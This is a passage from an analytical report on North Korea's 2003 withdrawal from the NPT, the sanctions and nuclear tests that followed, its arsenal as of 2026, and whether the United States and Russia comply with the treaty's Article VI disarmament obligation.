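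Each side could point to a breach by the other. IEER, an American research institute, argues in its *Compliance Assessment of North Korean and U.S. Obligations Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty* that the United States violated the Framework by naming North Korea as a target in its 2001 review. That broke an American assurance, but a hidden North Korean enrichment plant would have been a more serious breach because it would have defeated the purpose of the whole deal.

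The agreement then collapsed within weeks. In November the United States announced that the fuel oil shipments would stop. On 12 December North Korea told ElBaradei in a letter, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *Letter from the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2003), that it would lift the freeze the next day. Between 22 and 24 December North Korean staff cut the agency's seals and disabled surveillance equipment, and on 27 December the government ordered the inspectors out. They left on 31 December, according to the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Quits NPT, Says It Will Restart Nuclear Facilities*.

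### One day's notice

On 6 January 2003 the Board gave North Korea a last chance to comply. Four days later the government declared the "automatic and immediate effectuation" of its withdrawal, according to KCNA's *Text of North Korea's Statement on NPT Withdrawal* (2003). It argued that it had served all but one day of its notice in 1993 and that the suspension had only paused the notice period, so its withdrawal would take effect on 11 January. The Council's president, the French ambassador, received the letter on the 10th and passed it to the other members, according to UN News' *Security Council notified of DPR of Korea's withdrawal from nuclear arms accord* (2003).

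ElBaradei said that a withdrawal could take effect only after three months. North Korea's one-day argument has another weakness. A notice must state the events behind it, and the 1993 notice cited a military exercise that had long since ended and a dispute about two waste sites. If North Korea was relying on that notice, its reasons were ten years old, and if it was relying on what the United States had done in 2002, it needed a new notice with three months to run. Under Kirgis's view of short notice, the withdrawal was probably still valid. By 10 April 2003 three months had passed anyway, so the argument about the single day lost most of its practical importance.

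When it withdrew, the government said that it had no intention of making nuclear weapons and that its nuclear work "at this stage" would serve only peaceful purposes such as electricity. Pak Gil Yon, its ambassador to the United Nations, repeated this to reporters on 10 January. He also offered to prove it through a separate arrangement with the United States that excluded the IAEA, and warned that North Korea would treat sanctions as a declaration of war, according to the United Nations' *Press Conference by Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2003). PBS NewsHour's *North Korea Says It Will Withdraw From Global Nuclear Arms Treaty* (2003) also quotes him as saying that future developments would "entirely depend on the United States".

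The qualifier "at this stage" mattered, because by 6 April the foreign ministry was arguing that only a "tremendous military deterrent force" could prevent war. In February 2005 North Korea announced that it had nuclear weapons.

### The reasons of 1993 and 2003

When North Korea gave notice of withdrawal in 1993 and again in 2003, it complained of an American nuclear threat and said the IAEA took orders from Washington. It gave notice 15 days after the IAEA's Board demanded access in 1993, and four days after the Board did so in 2003. Both times it said the case was on its way to the Security Council for sanctions.

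In 1993 North Korea objected mostly to inspections. It protested that opening one military site would lead to demands to open the next, and that the International Atomic Energy Agency had ignored its request to inspect American bases in South Korea. It also accused the United States of still keeping nuclear weapons in the South, and dismissed Bush's 1991 announcement of their withdrawal as a trick. Ten years later KCNA, the North's state news agency, cited the same announcement as one reason North Korea had felt able to sign its safeguards agreement.

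By 2003 North Korea was complaining mainly about a broken bargain. The United States had stopped the oil shipments, refused a non-aggression treaty and included North Korea with Iraq and Iran in what President George W. Bush called an "axis of evil" in January 2002. In March 2002 American newspapers had reported that North Korea was on a list of possible nuclear targets. The threat was better documented than the one of 1993. North Korea's answer to the enrichment charge was much weaker. Its withdrawal statement mentions the charge only as another "nuclear suspicion" that Washington had raised.

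### What the Security Council did in 2003

On 12 February 2003 the IAEA Board voted 31 to 0 to refer the case to the Security Council, with Russia and Cuba abstaining. A week later the Council referred it to a group of experts. One diplomat joked to Reuters that the members would keep studying the case because they had never seen one like it. At the end of February North Korea reportedly persuaded a Non-Aligned Movement summit to drop a call for it to reverse its withdrawal. The summit's declaration only "noted" the withdrawal.

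When the Council's five permanent members met on 8 April, the United States led an attempt to agree a public statement criticising North Korea. China blocked the statement, with strong support from Russia. The full Council met in private the next day and, according to its president, members "expressed their concern". Nobody had put a sanctions resolution to a vote.

The United States did not push hard either. One of its diplomats said in February that sanctions were "not an issue right now", and du Preez and Potter report that Washington helped put the withdrawal on the Council's agenda before the three-month notice period ended but did not press the Council to act. They also link the Council's inaction to the split over the war in Iraq, North Korea's threat to treat sanctions as a declaration of war, and the presence on the Council of Pakistan, a severe critic of the NPT. Ford blames China,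 whose protection, he writes, kept the Council from acting until North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006.

### Is North Korea still a member?

Nobody has ruled on whether North Korea's withdrawal took effect. An IAEA official told Reuters in April 2003 that only the treaty's members could decide for certain, and their next review conference was two years away. Japan considered North Korea still bound because Tokyo had received no official notification, according to VOA's *Waiting Period Ends on North Korean Nuclear Treaty Withdraw* (2003). Du Preez and Potter, however, cite a letter addressed to the Security Council's presidency and to the treaty's parties. In a February 2003 resolution, the IAEA Board called North Korea's safeguards agreement "binding and in force", but the three-month notice period had not yet run out, so the resolution is consistent with either view.

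As of early April 2003, the three depositaries had issued no statement on whether or when North Korea's withdrawal took effect. North Korea did not attend the 2005 review conference, where the chair held its nameplate aside to avoid implying either that the country was still a member or that it had legally left. Ford calls the practice a "charade". Hiroshima for Peace's *Acceptance and Compliance with Nuclear Non-Proliferation Obligations* notes that the count of 191 members includes North Korea, but that the parties do not agree on the country's status.

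The International Peace Institute gives several reasons for this evasion. If North Korea came back, it would be convenient never to have recorded a departure. Recognising the exit would force governments either to leave it unpunished, which would suggest that a state may prepare for a bomb inside the treaty and then leave, or to punish a state for using a right the treaty gives it. It would also create a new kind of state, a former member with nuclear weapons. But the evasion also made a "return to the NPT" something North Korea could offer in negotiations, as it did in September 2005.

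During the 2026 review conference, North Korea's ambassador, Kim Song, accused the United States and its followers of "groundlessly" questioning North Korea's status, according to Euronews (2026). In the same statement, Kim called the withdrawal "a legitimate process", Asia Business Daily reported.

### Fear, leverage or a plan

North Korea says it left because it feared attack. The United States had kept nuclear weapons in South Korea, had considered striking the North in 1994 and had publicly singled it out in 2002. Ford doubts this explanation, since the North's conventional forces and its chemical and biological threats to Seoul had deterred an invasion for decades. That is a fair argument that the North did not need nuclear weapons, but its leaders could still have feared an attack. Colin Powell, then the American secretary of state, said in March 2003 that they were "uneasy" and believed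 Washington meant them harm. The invasion of Iraq that month clearly hardened their position, and their foreign ministry concluded that disarming through inspection invites war. But the invasion came ten weeks after North Korea left the treaty, so it can explain only what the North did afterward.

Bargaining explains North Korea's actions in 1993 well. It stopped one day short of leaving once the United States had agreed to talk, and the following year it secured a promise of two reactors and a yearly supply of oil. The Bush White House thought North Korea was trying to bargain again, and its spokesman described the approach as "the worse they act, the more they get". In April 2003 du Preez and Potter could not tell whether North Korea wanted a better deal or a deterrent, though they thought its nuclear restraint during the first weeks of the Iraq war pointed to a deal. But North Korea had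 already expelled the inspectors and left only a day for anyone to make an offer, and on 6 April it declared that even a non-aggression treaty would not help.

North Korea may have decided to seek weapons before either quarrel. It began work on its 5-megawatt reactor in the late 1970s, and the reactor was running by about the time the country joined the treaty. These dates do not fit KCNA's claim that North Korea chose this type of reactor because it had its own uranium and graphite, and only after the 1985 Soviet deal fell through. The reactor's design is weak evidence of a weapons programme, since Britain used similar reactors for both plutonium and electricity. The false declaration is stronger evidence, because North Korea appears to have separated plutonium more than once before inspectors could check, and then admitted to only one campaign.

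Experts disagree about when the weapons programme started. Some say the 1970s and others considerably later. The International Peace Institute suggests that the government chose gradually and kept its options open, which seems most likely. The samples are hard to reconcile with a purely peaceful programme, but a government set on building bombs as fast as possible would probably not have frozen plutonium production for eight years. Fear and the hope of a deal probably determined how far North Korea pursued weapons at any given time.

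They explain the timing of its exits less well. North Korea stayed in the treaty for its first six years as a member, while American nuclear weapons were stationed across the border. It gave notice of withdrawal 15 days after the Board told it to open two waste sites.

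## What did leaving cost North Korea, and had the treaty slowed it down?

North Korea's notice period ran out on 10 April 2003, three months after its announcement, and the Security Council had imposed no penalty. Two weeks later American, Chinese and North Korean officials met in Beijing. In August South Korea, Japan and Russia joined them in what became the Six-Party Talks, hosted by China.

### The promise to come back

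In a joint statement on 19 September 2005, North Korea committed to abandoning its nuclear weapons and programmes and returning "at an early date" to the NPT and IAEA safeguards. The United States affirmed that it had no intention of attacking it, and the other five governments agreed to discuss supplying a light-water reactor "at an appropriate time". A day later, North Korea's foreign ministry said the reactor had to come first.

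That same week the US Treasury accused Banco Delta Asia, a bank in Macau, of laundering money for North Korea, and the Macau authorities froze about $25 million. North Korea stayed away from the talks for a year, tested a bomb and then came back. Under a February 2007 deal, it shut down the Yongbyon reactor that July in exchange for fuel oil, and IAEA inspectors returned to monitor the shutdown. ElBaradei had reported that since the end of 2002 the agency could not draw "any conclusions" about North Korea's nuclear work, and he repeated this in the IAEA's *Application of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea (DPRK)* (2007).

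In June 2008 North Korea reportedly declared 37 kg of plutonium, according to the appendix on bomb material in Kristensen and Korda's *World nuclear forces* (2026), a chapter of SIPRI's yearbook. The talks broke down that December over how to check the figure. North Korea would not agree in writing to let inspectors take samples, the method that had shown its first declaration, in 1992, to be inaccurate. In April 2009, after the UN Security Council condemned a rocket launch, North Korea quit the talks and expelled the inspectors, who have not returned since.

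### Six tests

North Korea has tested six nuclear devices, all underground, so outsiders estimate their power from the earthquakes they caused. A common formula for hard rock is m = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ Y, where m is the seismic magnitude and Y is the yield in kilotons (thousands of tonnes of TNT). The Hiroshima bomb yielded about 15 kilotons. The table applies the formula to the US Geological Survey's magnitudes.

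| Test | Magnitude | Yield by the formula (kilotons) | What the Security Council then imposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 October 2006 | 4.3 | 0.6 | Resolution 1718: ban on heavy arms, nuclear and missile goods, and luxuries |
| 25 May 2009 | 4.7 | 2 | Resolution 1874: wider arms ban, cargo inspections, a panel of experts |
| 12 February 2013 | 5.1 | 7 | Resolution 2094: curbs on banking and cash transfers |
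| 6 January 2016 | 5.1 | 7 | Resolution 2270: inspection of all cargo, limits on coal and iron exports |
| 9 September 2016 | 5.3 | 14 | Resolution 2321: a fixed cap on coal exports |
| 3 September 2017 | 6.3 | 290 | Resolution 2375: ban on textile exports, cap on refined oil |

These yields are rough, because an error of 0.1 in the magnitude changes the result by more than a third, and the depth of the explosion also affects it. The test-ban organisation CTBTO measured a magnitude of 6.1 for the 2017 test, which gives about 160 kilotons. Most published estimates are between 100 and 250 kilotons. Even the low end of that range is several times the size of the Hiroshima bomb. North Korea said it had tested a hydrogen bomb.

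The UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1718 five days after North Korea's first nuclear test and more than three years after the withdrawal. It acted under Article 41 of the UN Charter, which allows only measures short of force, according to the American Society of International Law's commentary *Security Council Resolution 1718 on North Korea's Nuclear Test*. The Council demanded that North Korea "immediately retract" its withdrawal and return to the treaty. It also ordered the country to give up its nuclear weapons and to follow the NPT's rules for members and the terms of its safeguards agreement. North Korea has therefore had those duties under the UN Charter since 2006, whether or not its withdrawal took effect.

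### What the sanctions did to trade

The early sanctions had no visible effect on North Korea's overall trade. South Korea's trade agency, KOTRA, estimates that the North's exports more than tripled between 2006 and 2013, from about $0.9 billion to $3.2 billion. China bought most of them, largely coal and other minerals, which the Security Council had not yet restricted.

In 2016 and 2017 the Council extended its sanctions to whole industries. After long-range missile launches in 2017, it banned exports of coal, iron ore, lead and seafood, cut deliveries of refined oil to 500,000 barrels a year and told governments to send North Korean workers home. China largely enforced the bans at first. North Korea's exports fell by more than 90 per cent, from $2.8 billion in 2016 to $0.24 billion in 2018. South Korea's central bank estimated that the North's economy shrank by 4.1 per cent in 2018, its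 worst year since 1997.

Imports held up much better. They were still $2.6 billion in 2018, more than ten times what the country officially earned from exports. Reserves, smuggling, workers' wages and theft must have covered the gap, though outsiders cannot establish how much each contributed. It is hard to judge the effect of sanctions from later figures, because North Korea closed its borders against Covid in January 2020, and by 2021 its total trade was a quarter of the 2018 level.

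The best evidence that the bans hurt is that Kim Jong Un sought to have them eased at his second summit with Donald Trump, in Hanoi in February 2019. By North Korea's account, he offered to dismantle the Yongbyon plants in return for relief from five sanctions resolutions passed in 2016 and 2017. Trump thought the offer too small, partly because North Korea was also enriching uranium elsewhere, and the summit ended without a deal. Economic pressure had led North Korea to offer its best-known nuclear site, but it kept producing bomb material.

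### How enforcement weakened

The UN's panel of experts reported for years that North Korean ships were loading banned oil at sea and that banned North Korean coal was still reaching foreign buyers. In May 2022 China and Russia vetoed new sanctions proposed in response to a long-range missile launch, the first veto of a sanctions resolution on North Korea since the Council began passing them in 2006.

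Russia then began buying North Korean artillery shells for its war in Ukraine, and North Korea later sent troops. Observers say North Korea is receiving military technology in return, according to The Straits Times' *North Korea says it is not bound by nuclear non-proliferation treaty*. On 28 March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel, which had been investigating those arms shipments. Thirteen of the Council's 15 members voted to keep it, and China abstained. The panel stopped work at the end of April. Eleven governments, including the United States, South Korea and Japan, have since set up their own monitoring team, but it has no UN mandate.

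The sanctions themselves remain in force, as the EU (2026) reminded the IAEA Board in September. It also complained that Russian officials now call North Korea's denuclearisation a "closed issue", although Russia voted for the resolutions that require it. Russia or China can veto any attempt to tighten the sanctions or restore the panel, and the United States, Britain or France can veto any attempt to lift the sanctions.

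Theft has also reduced the economic harm from trade bans. The FBI blamed North Korea for stealing about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025, roughly six times the country's official exports in 2018. The economy has recovered, and South Korea's central bank estimated that it grew by 3.7 per cent in 2024.

### The arsenal in 2026

Kristensen and Korda estimate that by January 2026 North Korea had assembled around 60 warheads and had enough material for at least 90. They think only a few are thermonuclear, and they know of no public evidence of a working warhead for its intercontinental missiles.

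Other estimates vary. Euronews reported that Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, spoke of "a few dozen warheads" in April 2026. In August Trump put the number at 57, and a day later South Korea's defence minister, Ahn Gyu-back, told parliament it was between 80 and 120, an estimate from private research institutes. Infobae's *Corea del Norte construyó una nueva planta de enriquecimiento de uranio* (2026) ("North Korea built a new uranium enrichment plant") reports both figures. The Federation of American Scientists also estimates about 60, but Kristensen and Korda publish their work there too, so its estimate is hardly independent.

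The uncertainty is mostly about uranium. The SIPRI appendix estimates that North Korea had about 40 kg of plutonium and between 330 and 1,860 kg of highly enriched uranium at the start of 2025. That equals five of the IAEA's "significant quantities" of plutonium and between 12 and 66 of uranium. Material for 90 warheads therefore implies that North Korea's designs need less than a significant quantity each, that it has produced much more material since then, or both.

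North Korea is certainly adding enrichment capacity. An IAEA report dated 28 August 2026 identified a second enrichment plant at Yongbyon, with room for up to 28 cascades (linked groups of centrifuges), and signs that a new annex at Kangson, near Pyongyang, had been running since January, according to The Straits Times' *North Korea builds new Yongbyon uranium enrichment facility, IAEA says*. Builders started extending the original Yongbyon plant in mid-September. Grossi told the Board on 18 November that the exterior was complete by late October, according to The Straits Times' *North Korea is expanding its original uranium enrichment facility* (2026).

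VERTIC, a British organisation that studies treaty verification, estimates the combined capacity of the known plants at 90,900 SWU a year. *New enrichment facility in North Korea* (International Panel on Fissile Materials, 2026) calculates that this would be enough for about 375 kg of weapon-grade uranium a year, or some 13 significant quantities. A 2025 analysis by the James Martin Center, an American research institute, put the output of 28 cascades at about 85 kg a year, enough for three or four warheads. Both estimates rest on photographs and assumptions about the centrifuges. Kim says that capacity to make weapon-grade material has more than doubled in five years (Davenport, *North Korea Unveils New Enrichment Facility*, 2026), but no inspector can check this.

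North Korea's officials now reject the idea of returning to the treaty. On 7 May 2026, during the review conference, its UN ambassador said the country "is not bound by the NPT in any case" (Gokmen, 2026). In September the foreign minister, Choe Son Hui, said the country's will to keep nuclear weapons "forever" was unchanged (Hou, 2026, *North Korea slams ‘unrealistic’ calls for denuclearization by US, ROK, Japan*). Four days later the vice foreign minister told the General Assembly that the country's nuclear status "can never be reversed in any circumstances" (The Korea Times, 2026, *Senior NK diplomat says nuclear status can never be reversed*).

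Some of this is a bargaining position. Kim has said he could return to talks if the United States respected North Korea's nuclear status, and experts think he wants recognition so he can demand an end to UN sanctions. Trump said in November 2026 that he might meet Kim during a trip to China, but no meeting took place. Experts quoted in *Trump floats Kim summit in China* (Park, 2026) fear a deal that would ease sanctions and leave North Korea with the short-range missiles that threaten the South.

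### Did the treaty delay the bomb?

North Korea ran its reactor for six years as a treaty member before any inspector could look at it. The case that the treaty slowed the programme therefore depends on the freeze of 1994 to 2002.

A reactor of the Yongbyon type makes about 0.9 grams of plutonium per megawatt-day of heat. At 20 megawatts of heat, running 70 per cent of the time, that is 20 × 365 × 0.7 × 0.9, or about 4.6 kg a year. Eight years of freeze would have prevented the production of about 37 kg, nearly as much as the whole stock today. The actual amount may have been smaller, since the reactor has often run badly. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Imagery Update of Activities at North Korea’s Yongbyon Site* (2025) gives four to six kilograms as a reasonable estimate for the latest reprocessing campaign. That is about a year's output by this calculation, though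 more than three years had passed since the previous campaign.

The inspectors were also watching about 8,000 spent fuel rods, unloaded in 1994, which held roughly 25 kg of plutonium. North Korea could probably have separated the plutonium within a year or two, but the rods stayed in sealed cans until 2003. After the inspectors left, North Korea reprocessed the rods and very likely used some of the plutonium in its first test. The freeze only delayed North Korea's use of this material, by about eight years.

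The unfinished larger reactor could have made far more. If it had been finished on schedule and run at full output, it would have produced 280 to 350 kg by the end of 2002. If it had started in 1998 and run at half capacity, it would still have made at least 100 kg. But in those years North Korea's economy was collapsing and its people were starving, so it might not have finished the reactor at all. It has not finished it since 2003 either, when the only obstacle was the site's decay during the freeze.

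But North Korea hid enrichment work during the same years. Pervez Musharraf, then Pakistan's president, wrote in 2006 that A. Q. Khan, the engineer behind Pakistan's own enrichment programme, had sent the North nearly two dozen centrifuges. At 5 SWU a year each, 24 centrifuges would need 45 years to enrich enough natural uranium for one significant quantity, so their value was as models to copy. The CIA warned in 2002 that North Korea was building a plant that could make enough uranium for two or more bombs a year, perhaps by the middle of the decade. Outsiders first saw an enrichment plant in November 2010, at Yongbyon. The North Korean hosts told Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, that its 2,000 centrifuges could do 8,000 SWU a year, enough for about one and a half significant quantities a year.

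By the end of 2002 the secret uranium programme had probably given North Korea know-how and parts but little or no bomb material, while the freeze had prevented it from producing several bombs' worth of plutonium. In the short run the freeze held back the weapons effort far more than the cheating advanced it. The longer-run balance is less favourable to the freeze, because uranium now supplies most of North Korea's bomb material and centrifuge plants are much easier to hide than reactors. But it is hard to blame the freeze for that, since a government that wanted bombs had good reason to seek a second route anyway.

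North Korea also gained little technology by joining the treaty. The Soviet reactors never came, and its engineers already had a published British reactor design. The American-led consortium suspended work on the two promised light-water reactors in 2003 and cancelled them in 2006. The fuel oil helped, but it went to power stations.

The treaty probably did slow North Korea's programme, by up to eight years for plutonium and hardly at all for enrichment, though it is hard to say how much credit it deserves for the freeze. The United States threatened force and supplied oil in exchange, and its satellites had spotted the reactor before any inspector arrived. But samples from treaty inspections proved the 1992 declaration false, and inspectors verified the freeze. The United States also had a particular reason to settle in 1994, because members were to decide the following year whether to extend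 the NPT indefinitely. Without the treaty, there would have been less evidence against North Korea and less urgency about acting on it.

### What another government might learn

Leaving the treaty itself brought North Korea very few penalties. It had already lost the oil over the enrichment charge, and the reactors were already in doubt. The Council did nothing for the next three years. It then imposed sanctions for nuclear and missile tests, but these did not cut deeply into trade until more than a decade after the withdrawal. By then North Korea had tested a weapon much more powerful than the Hiroshima bomb. Another government could reasonably conclude that testing is the dangerous step, and that a state that left without testing might face only protests.

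Another government should be slower to conclude that it could do what North Korea did. North Korea left with spent fuel ready for reprocessing, artillery within range of Seoul, and China willing to shield it in the UN Security Council. It also had little trade to lose. Its exports in 2018 were about $2.5 billion lower than in 2016. South Korea exported about $600 billion of goods in 2018, and a proportional loss would have cost it more than $500 billion in a single year.

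## Have the United States and Russia broken the treaty?

North Korea hid its plutonium work, and inspectors found evidence of it in samples, but the facts behind the accusations against the United States and Russia are mostly public. The United States and Russia each keep thousands of nuclear warheads, and neither conceals that it stations some with allies. Governments disagree about whether the NPT forbids these practices.

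Most of the argument is about Article VI, the disarmament obligation. The rest is about Articles I and II, which ban the transfer of nuclear weapons.

### What Article VI demands

Under Article VI, each party "undertakes to pursue negotiations in good faith" on measures to end the nuclear arms race at an early date, on measures towards nuclear disarmament, and on a treaty on general and complete disarmament, which would also cover conventional forces. The words "at an early date" apply only to the arms race.

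The first American and Soviet drafts did not include Article VI. Christopher Ford (2007) describes how it was added in *Interpreting Article VI of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*. India and Egypt wanted the treaty to require cuts in nuclear stockpiles. The two superpowers refused, arguing that tying non-proliferation to disarmament would put both at risk. In 1967 Mexico proposed that the parties pursue negotiations in good faith on a list of specific measures. Washington and Moscow kept the phrase about good faith but dropped the list. Jorge Castañeda, the Mexican ambassador who introduced the wording, called it an "imperfect obligation", according to Chatham House's *Disarmament as Politics*.

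The International Court of Justice (ICJ, 1996), the UN's court for disputes between states, read the clause more strictly. The UN General Assembly had asked it whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. The judges could not decide whether it does in extreme self-defence, when a state's survival is at stake, and then discussed disarmament as the best way to resolve the difficulty.

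Lawyers distinguish a duty of conduct, such as a doctor's duty to treat a patient with care, from a duty of result, such as a builder's duty to deliver the house. The judges held that Article VI goes beyond conduct and requires a precise result, nuclear disarmament in all its aspects. They called this a "twofold obligation to pursue and to conclude negotiations". All fourteen judges voted that this duty exists.

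Ford, then an American official responsible for non-proliferation, thinks they were wrong. Advisory opinions are not binding, and no one had asked the court about Article VI. One of its judges, Stephen Schwebel, called the passage a dictum, a remark on something outside the question. Ford also argues from the text that the drafters wrote a firm duty for safeguards but in Article VI wrote only "pursue". A state can honestly pursue negotiations and fail because another state will not agree. Gerard Smith, one of the American negotiators, likewise said that the article "does not require us to achieve any disarmament agreement".

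Ford is probably right about the word "conclude". No state can conclude a treaty alone, and the drafting history shows that the superpowers refused to promise particular steps. He is less convincing when he uses the preamble to argue that the treaty calls for eliminating nuclear weapons only under a treaty on general disarmament. Article VI lists nuclear disarmament separately, which would add little if it had to wait for general disarmament. Ford also argues that if the United States is in breach, so is nearly every member, because hardly any government is working on general disarmament. That is true of general disarmament, but only states with nuclear weapons can negotiate to give them up.

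Even on Ford's reading, the duty requires negotiations to be in good faith. Remarks published in July 2026 by PNND, a network of legislators who work for disarmament, describe good faith as working sincerely towards the agreed aim, by negotiation or other means. In a 1969 case about the North Sea seabed, the ICJ held that negotiations are not meaningful if a party insists on its own position without considering any change to it. That test provides a way to judge conduct without relying on the disputed 1996 passage.

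In a 2011 book on the treaty, Joyner argues that the NPT is a contract with three equal purposes: non-proliferation, disarmament and peaceful use. If so, a nuclear-weapon state that neglects disarmament is in a poor position to demand that others keep their side. A review from the Arms Control Association accuses him of choosing his facts selectively, but accepts that the nuclear-weapon states' early drafts covered only non-proliferation and that the articles on disarmament and peaceful use were added once other states joined the talks. In *Misinterpreting the NPT*, a speech from a debate with Joyner at the Carnegie Endowment (2011), Ford (2011) called Joyner's argument the best legal case yet made for that view but still thought it wrong on the key issues. Elsewhere he warns that other members use complaints about Article VI to excuse their own breaches.

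### What the warhead numbers show

The table gives military stockpiles, which exclude warheads that have been retired and are waiting for someone to take them apart.

| | Cold War peak | Around 2010 | January 2026 | Retired warheads, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 31,255 (1967) | 5,066 (2010) | about 3,700 | about 1,340 |
| Russia | more than 40,700 (1986) | about 4,850 (2009); about 4,480 (2013) | about 4,400 | about 1,020 |

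The American figures up to 2010 are official, from the U.S. Department of Energy's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2024). Russia publishes no total, so all its figures are outside estimates. The Soviet peak is from the Carnegie Endowment (2005). The 2009 estimate, reproduced in CNDP's *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*, counts only operational warheads and excludes an estimated 8,150 in reserve or awaiting disassembly. The 2013 figure, from Kristensen and Norris's *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013* (2013), matches the others better than the 2009 estimate does. The 2026 numbers are from Kristensen and Korda.

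The United States and Russia have both cut their nuclear stockpiles by almost nine-tenths from the peak. A government that had ignored Article VI altogether would not have made cuts this large. In 2007, Ford called the American record of compliance excellent.

The timing of the reductions reflects less well on the two countries. The treaty took effect in 1970, and the Soviet stockpile kept growing for another sixteen years. The American stockpile fell by only 15 per cent between 1970 and 1989, then by more than 11,500 warheads, or about 1,150 a year, over the next ten years. It fell by about 100 a year between 2010 and 2023, and by closer to 15 a year since 2017. The estimate of Russia's stockpile has hardly changed since 2013. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) points out that officials often credit recent arms control agreements for the reductions,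 although the great bulk of the reductions came in the 1990s.

The United States is also dismantling retired warheads more slowly. It dismantled 1,369 in fiscal year 1994 and 69 in fiscal year 2023, the fewest in any year of the published series.

Meanwhile, both countries are replacing nearly everything that carries a warhead. The United States is building a new land-based missile (Sentinel), at least 12 new submarines and at least 100 new bombers. It is also developing the W93, its first new warhead design since the Cold War, and a nuclear cruise missile for ships and submarines. According to Kristensen and Korda, it pledged in 1992 not to develop such a missile. Russia is replacing its Soviet-era missiles and submarines. In October 2025 it tested a nuclear-powered cruise missile and, by its own account, a nuclear-armed torpedo called Poseidon.

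The American Sentinel missile is at least four years late and about 81 per cent over its original cost, and Russia's Sarmat missile is more than eight years late. But the plans extend decades ahead. The American navy expects to bring an upgraded submarine missile into service in 2039, and the missiles that Sentinel was meant to replace will now stay in their silos until at least 2050.

Article VI requires states to negotiate and doesn't forbid any of this. A state may renew its weapons in case the talks fail. Likewise, cuts a government made for its own reasons, such as cost or obsolescence, don't prove that it was negotiating. Kristensen and colleagues write that the nuclear-armed states' plans conflict with the treaty's "objective and spirit", which is a weaker charge than breach.

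### Is anyone negotiating?

Nothing has replaced New START since it expired in February 2026. At the review conference that spring, each of the three largest nuclear powers described itself as the willing party, according to Arms Control Today. The American delegate, Christopher Yeaw, said all five nuclear-weapon states had duties under Article VI and that Washington had proposed talks among several powers. Russia wanted both sides to respect the New START limits for one more year while they explored a successor. China's delegate, Sun Xiaobo, called the American proposal an attempt to shift responsibility onto others and said China had "no interest" in it.

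Under the 1969 test, these positions look weak but can still be defended. Washington can argue that a bilateral deal no longer makes sense while China's stockpile grows, though China has about 620 warheads to America's 3,700. Moscow can argue that it made an offer, though it had already suspended its participation in New START in 2023. Ford's reading allows each to blame another country.

The joint conduct of the five nuclear-weapon states is harder to excuse. They removed language from the conference's draft that called on them to begin disarmament negotiations, or even to pursue discussions urgently, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026). They also removed milder requests for transparency. The last draft asked only for "constructive dialogue" that could help future arms control discussions. The call for negotiations repeated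 a duty they already had, so accepting it would have been no burden if they meant to carry it out, though rejecting it isn't the same as refusing to negotiate.

Under the ICJ's reading of Article VI, the United States and Russia have not met their obligations. The article sets no deadline, so nobody can say when they became late, and Ford is right that this makes the court's reading a poor test of compliance. Under Ford's reading, the two countries had a respectable defence while they were negotiating reductions, but it has become much weaker since February 2026.

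### Why the Marshall Islands got no ruling

The Marshall Islands, now an independent state in the Pacific, has tried to get a court to decide. The United States exploded 67 nuclear weapons there while it administered the islands. In April 2014 the Marshall Islands brought cases at the ICJ against all nine nuclear-armed states. It also sued the United States in an American federal court.

The ICJ can hear a case only if both states accept its authority. Britain, India and Pakistan had done so in advance through general declarations. The other six states the Marshall Islands sued, including the United States and Russia, would have had to agree to the particular case against them. None did, according to Fietta's *ICJ declines jurisdiction in Marshall Islands nuclear weapons cases*, so the cases against the United States and Russia never started.

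Of the three defendants whose cases went ahead, only Britain was an NPT member. The ICJ's *Summary of the Judgment of 5 October 2016* (2016) explains that the case against it ended on a preliminary point. The court can settle only a dispute that already exists when the case arrives, and the accused state must have known, or could not have been unaware, that the other side opposed its view. The Marshall Islands pointed to a 2013 speech in which its foreign minister urged the nuclear-weapon states to intensify their efforts. The majority took that as encouragement, not as an accusation. In February 2014 the Marshall Islands went further, telling a conference in Nayarit, Mexico, that states with nuclear arsenals were failing to meet their legal obligations. But Britain was not at the conference, and the speech did not specify what Britain had done wrong.

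The judges split eight to eight, and the president's casting vote ended the case. The vice-president, Abdulqawi Yusuf, objected that the majority had introduced a new test of "awareness", and he thought a dispute had begun to form before the case was filed. The case against India also failed, by nine votes to seven, according to McNair Chambers.

A formal letter accusing Britain of breach would probably have fixed the defect. But Britain closed that route within five months, in February 2017, by changing its declaration to exclude disputes about nuclear disarmament unless all the other nuclear-weapon states had also accepted the court's jurisdiction and were parties to the case.

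The American case ended on 31 July 2017, when a federal appeals court upheld its dismissal. McKeown (2017), in *Republic of the Marshall Islands v. United States of America*, wrote for the judges that Article VI is not "self-executing", so American courts cannot enforce it directly. It calls for future negotiations, which the US constitution leaves to the president. She wrote that ordering the government to negotiate in good faith would make the judiciary a "nanny to the executive". The American government accepted that the treaty binds it and that a breach could lead to remedies under international law, but it had not agreed to let the ICJ decide whether it had breached the treaty.

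None of these judgments cleared the defendants. No judge reached the question of whether they had complied.

### American bombs on allied bases

The charges about transfers are older than the treaty. Under NATO's nuclear-sharing arrangements, the United States keeps bombs at air bases in allied countries, and some of those countries' pilots train to drop them. Kristensen and Korda estimate that 100 to 120 bombs are at six or seven bases in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Türkiye and possibly Britain. All are B61-12s, which crews can set to yields between 0.3 and 50 kilotons.

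In peacetime the US Air Force has custody of the bombs, and nobody can arm them without codes that the American president controls. If the president ordered their use in a war, American crews would release them to allied aircraft.

American nuclear weapons first arrived in Europe in 1954. In the 1960s Soviet negotiators particularly wanted to stop a planned NATO fleet of nuclear-armed ships with crews from several countries. The United States gave up the fleet, and by the end of 1966 the two sides were settling on wording that bans transferring nuclear weapons or control over them but does not mention stationing them in other countries.

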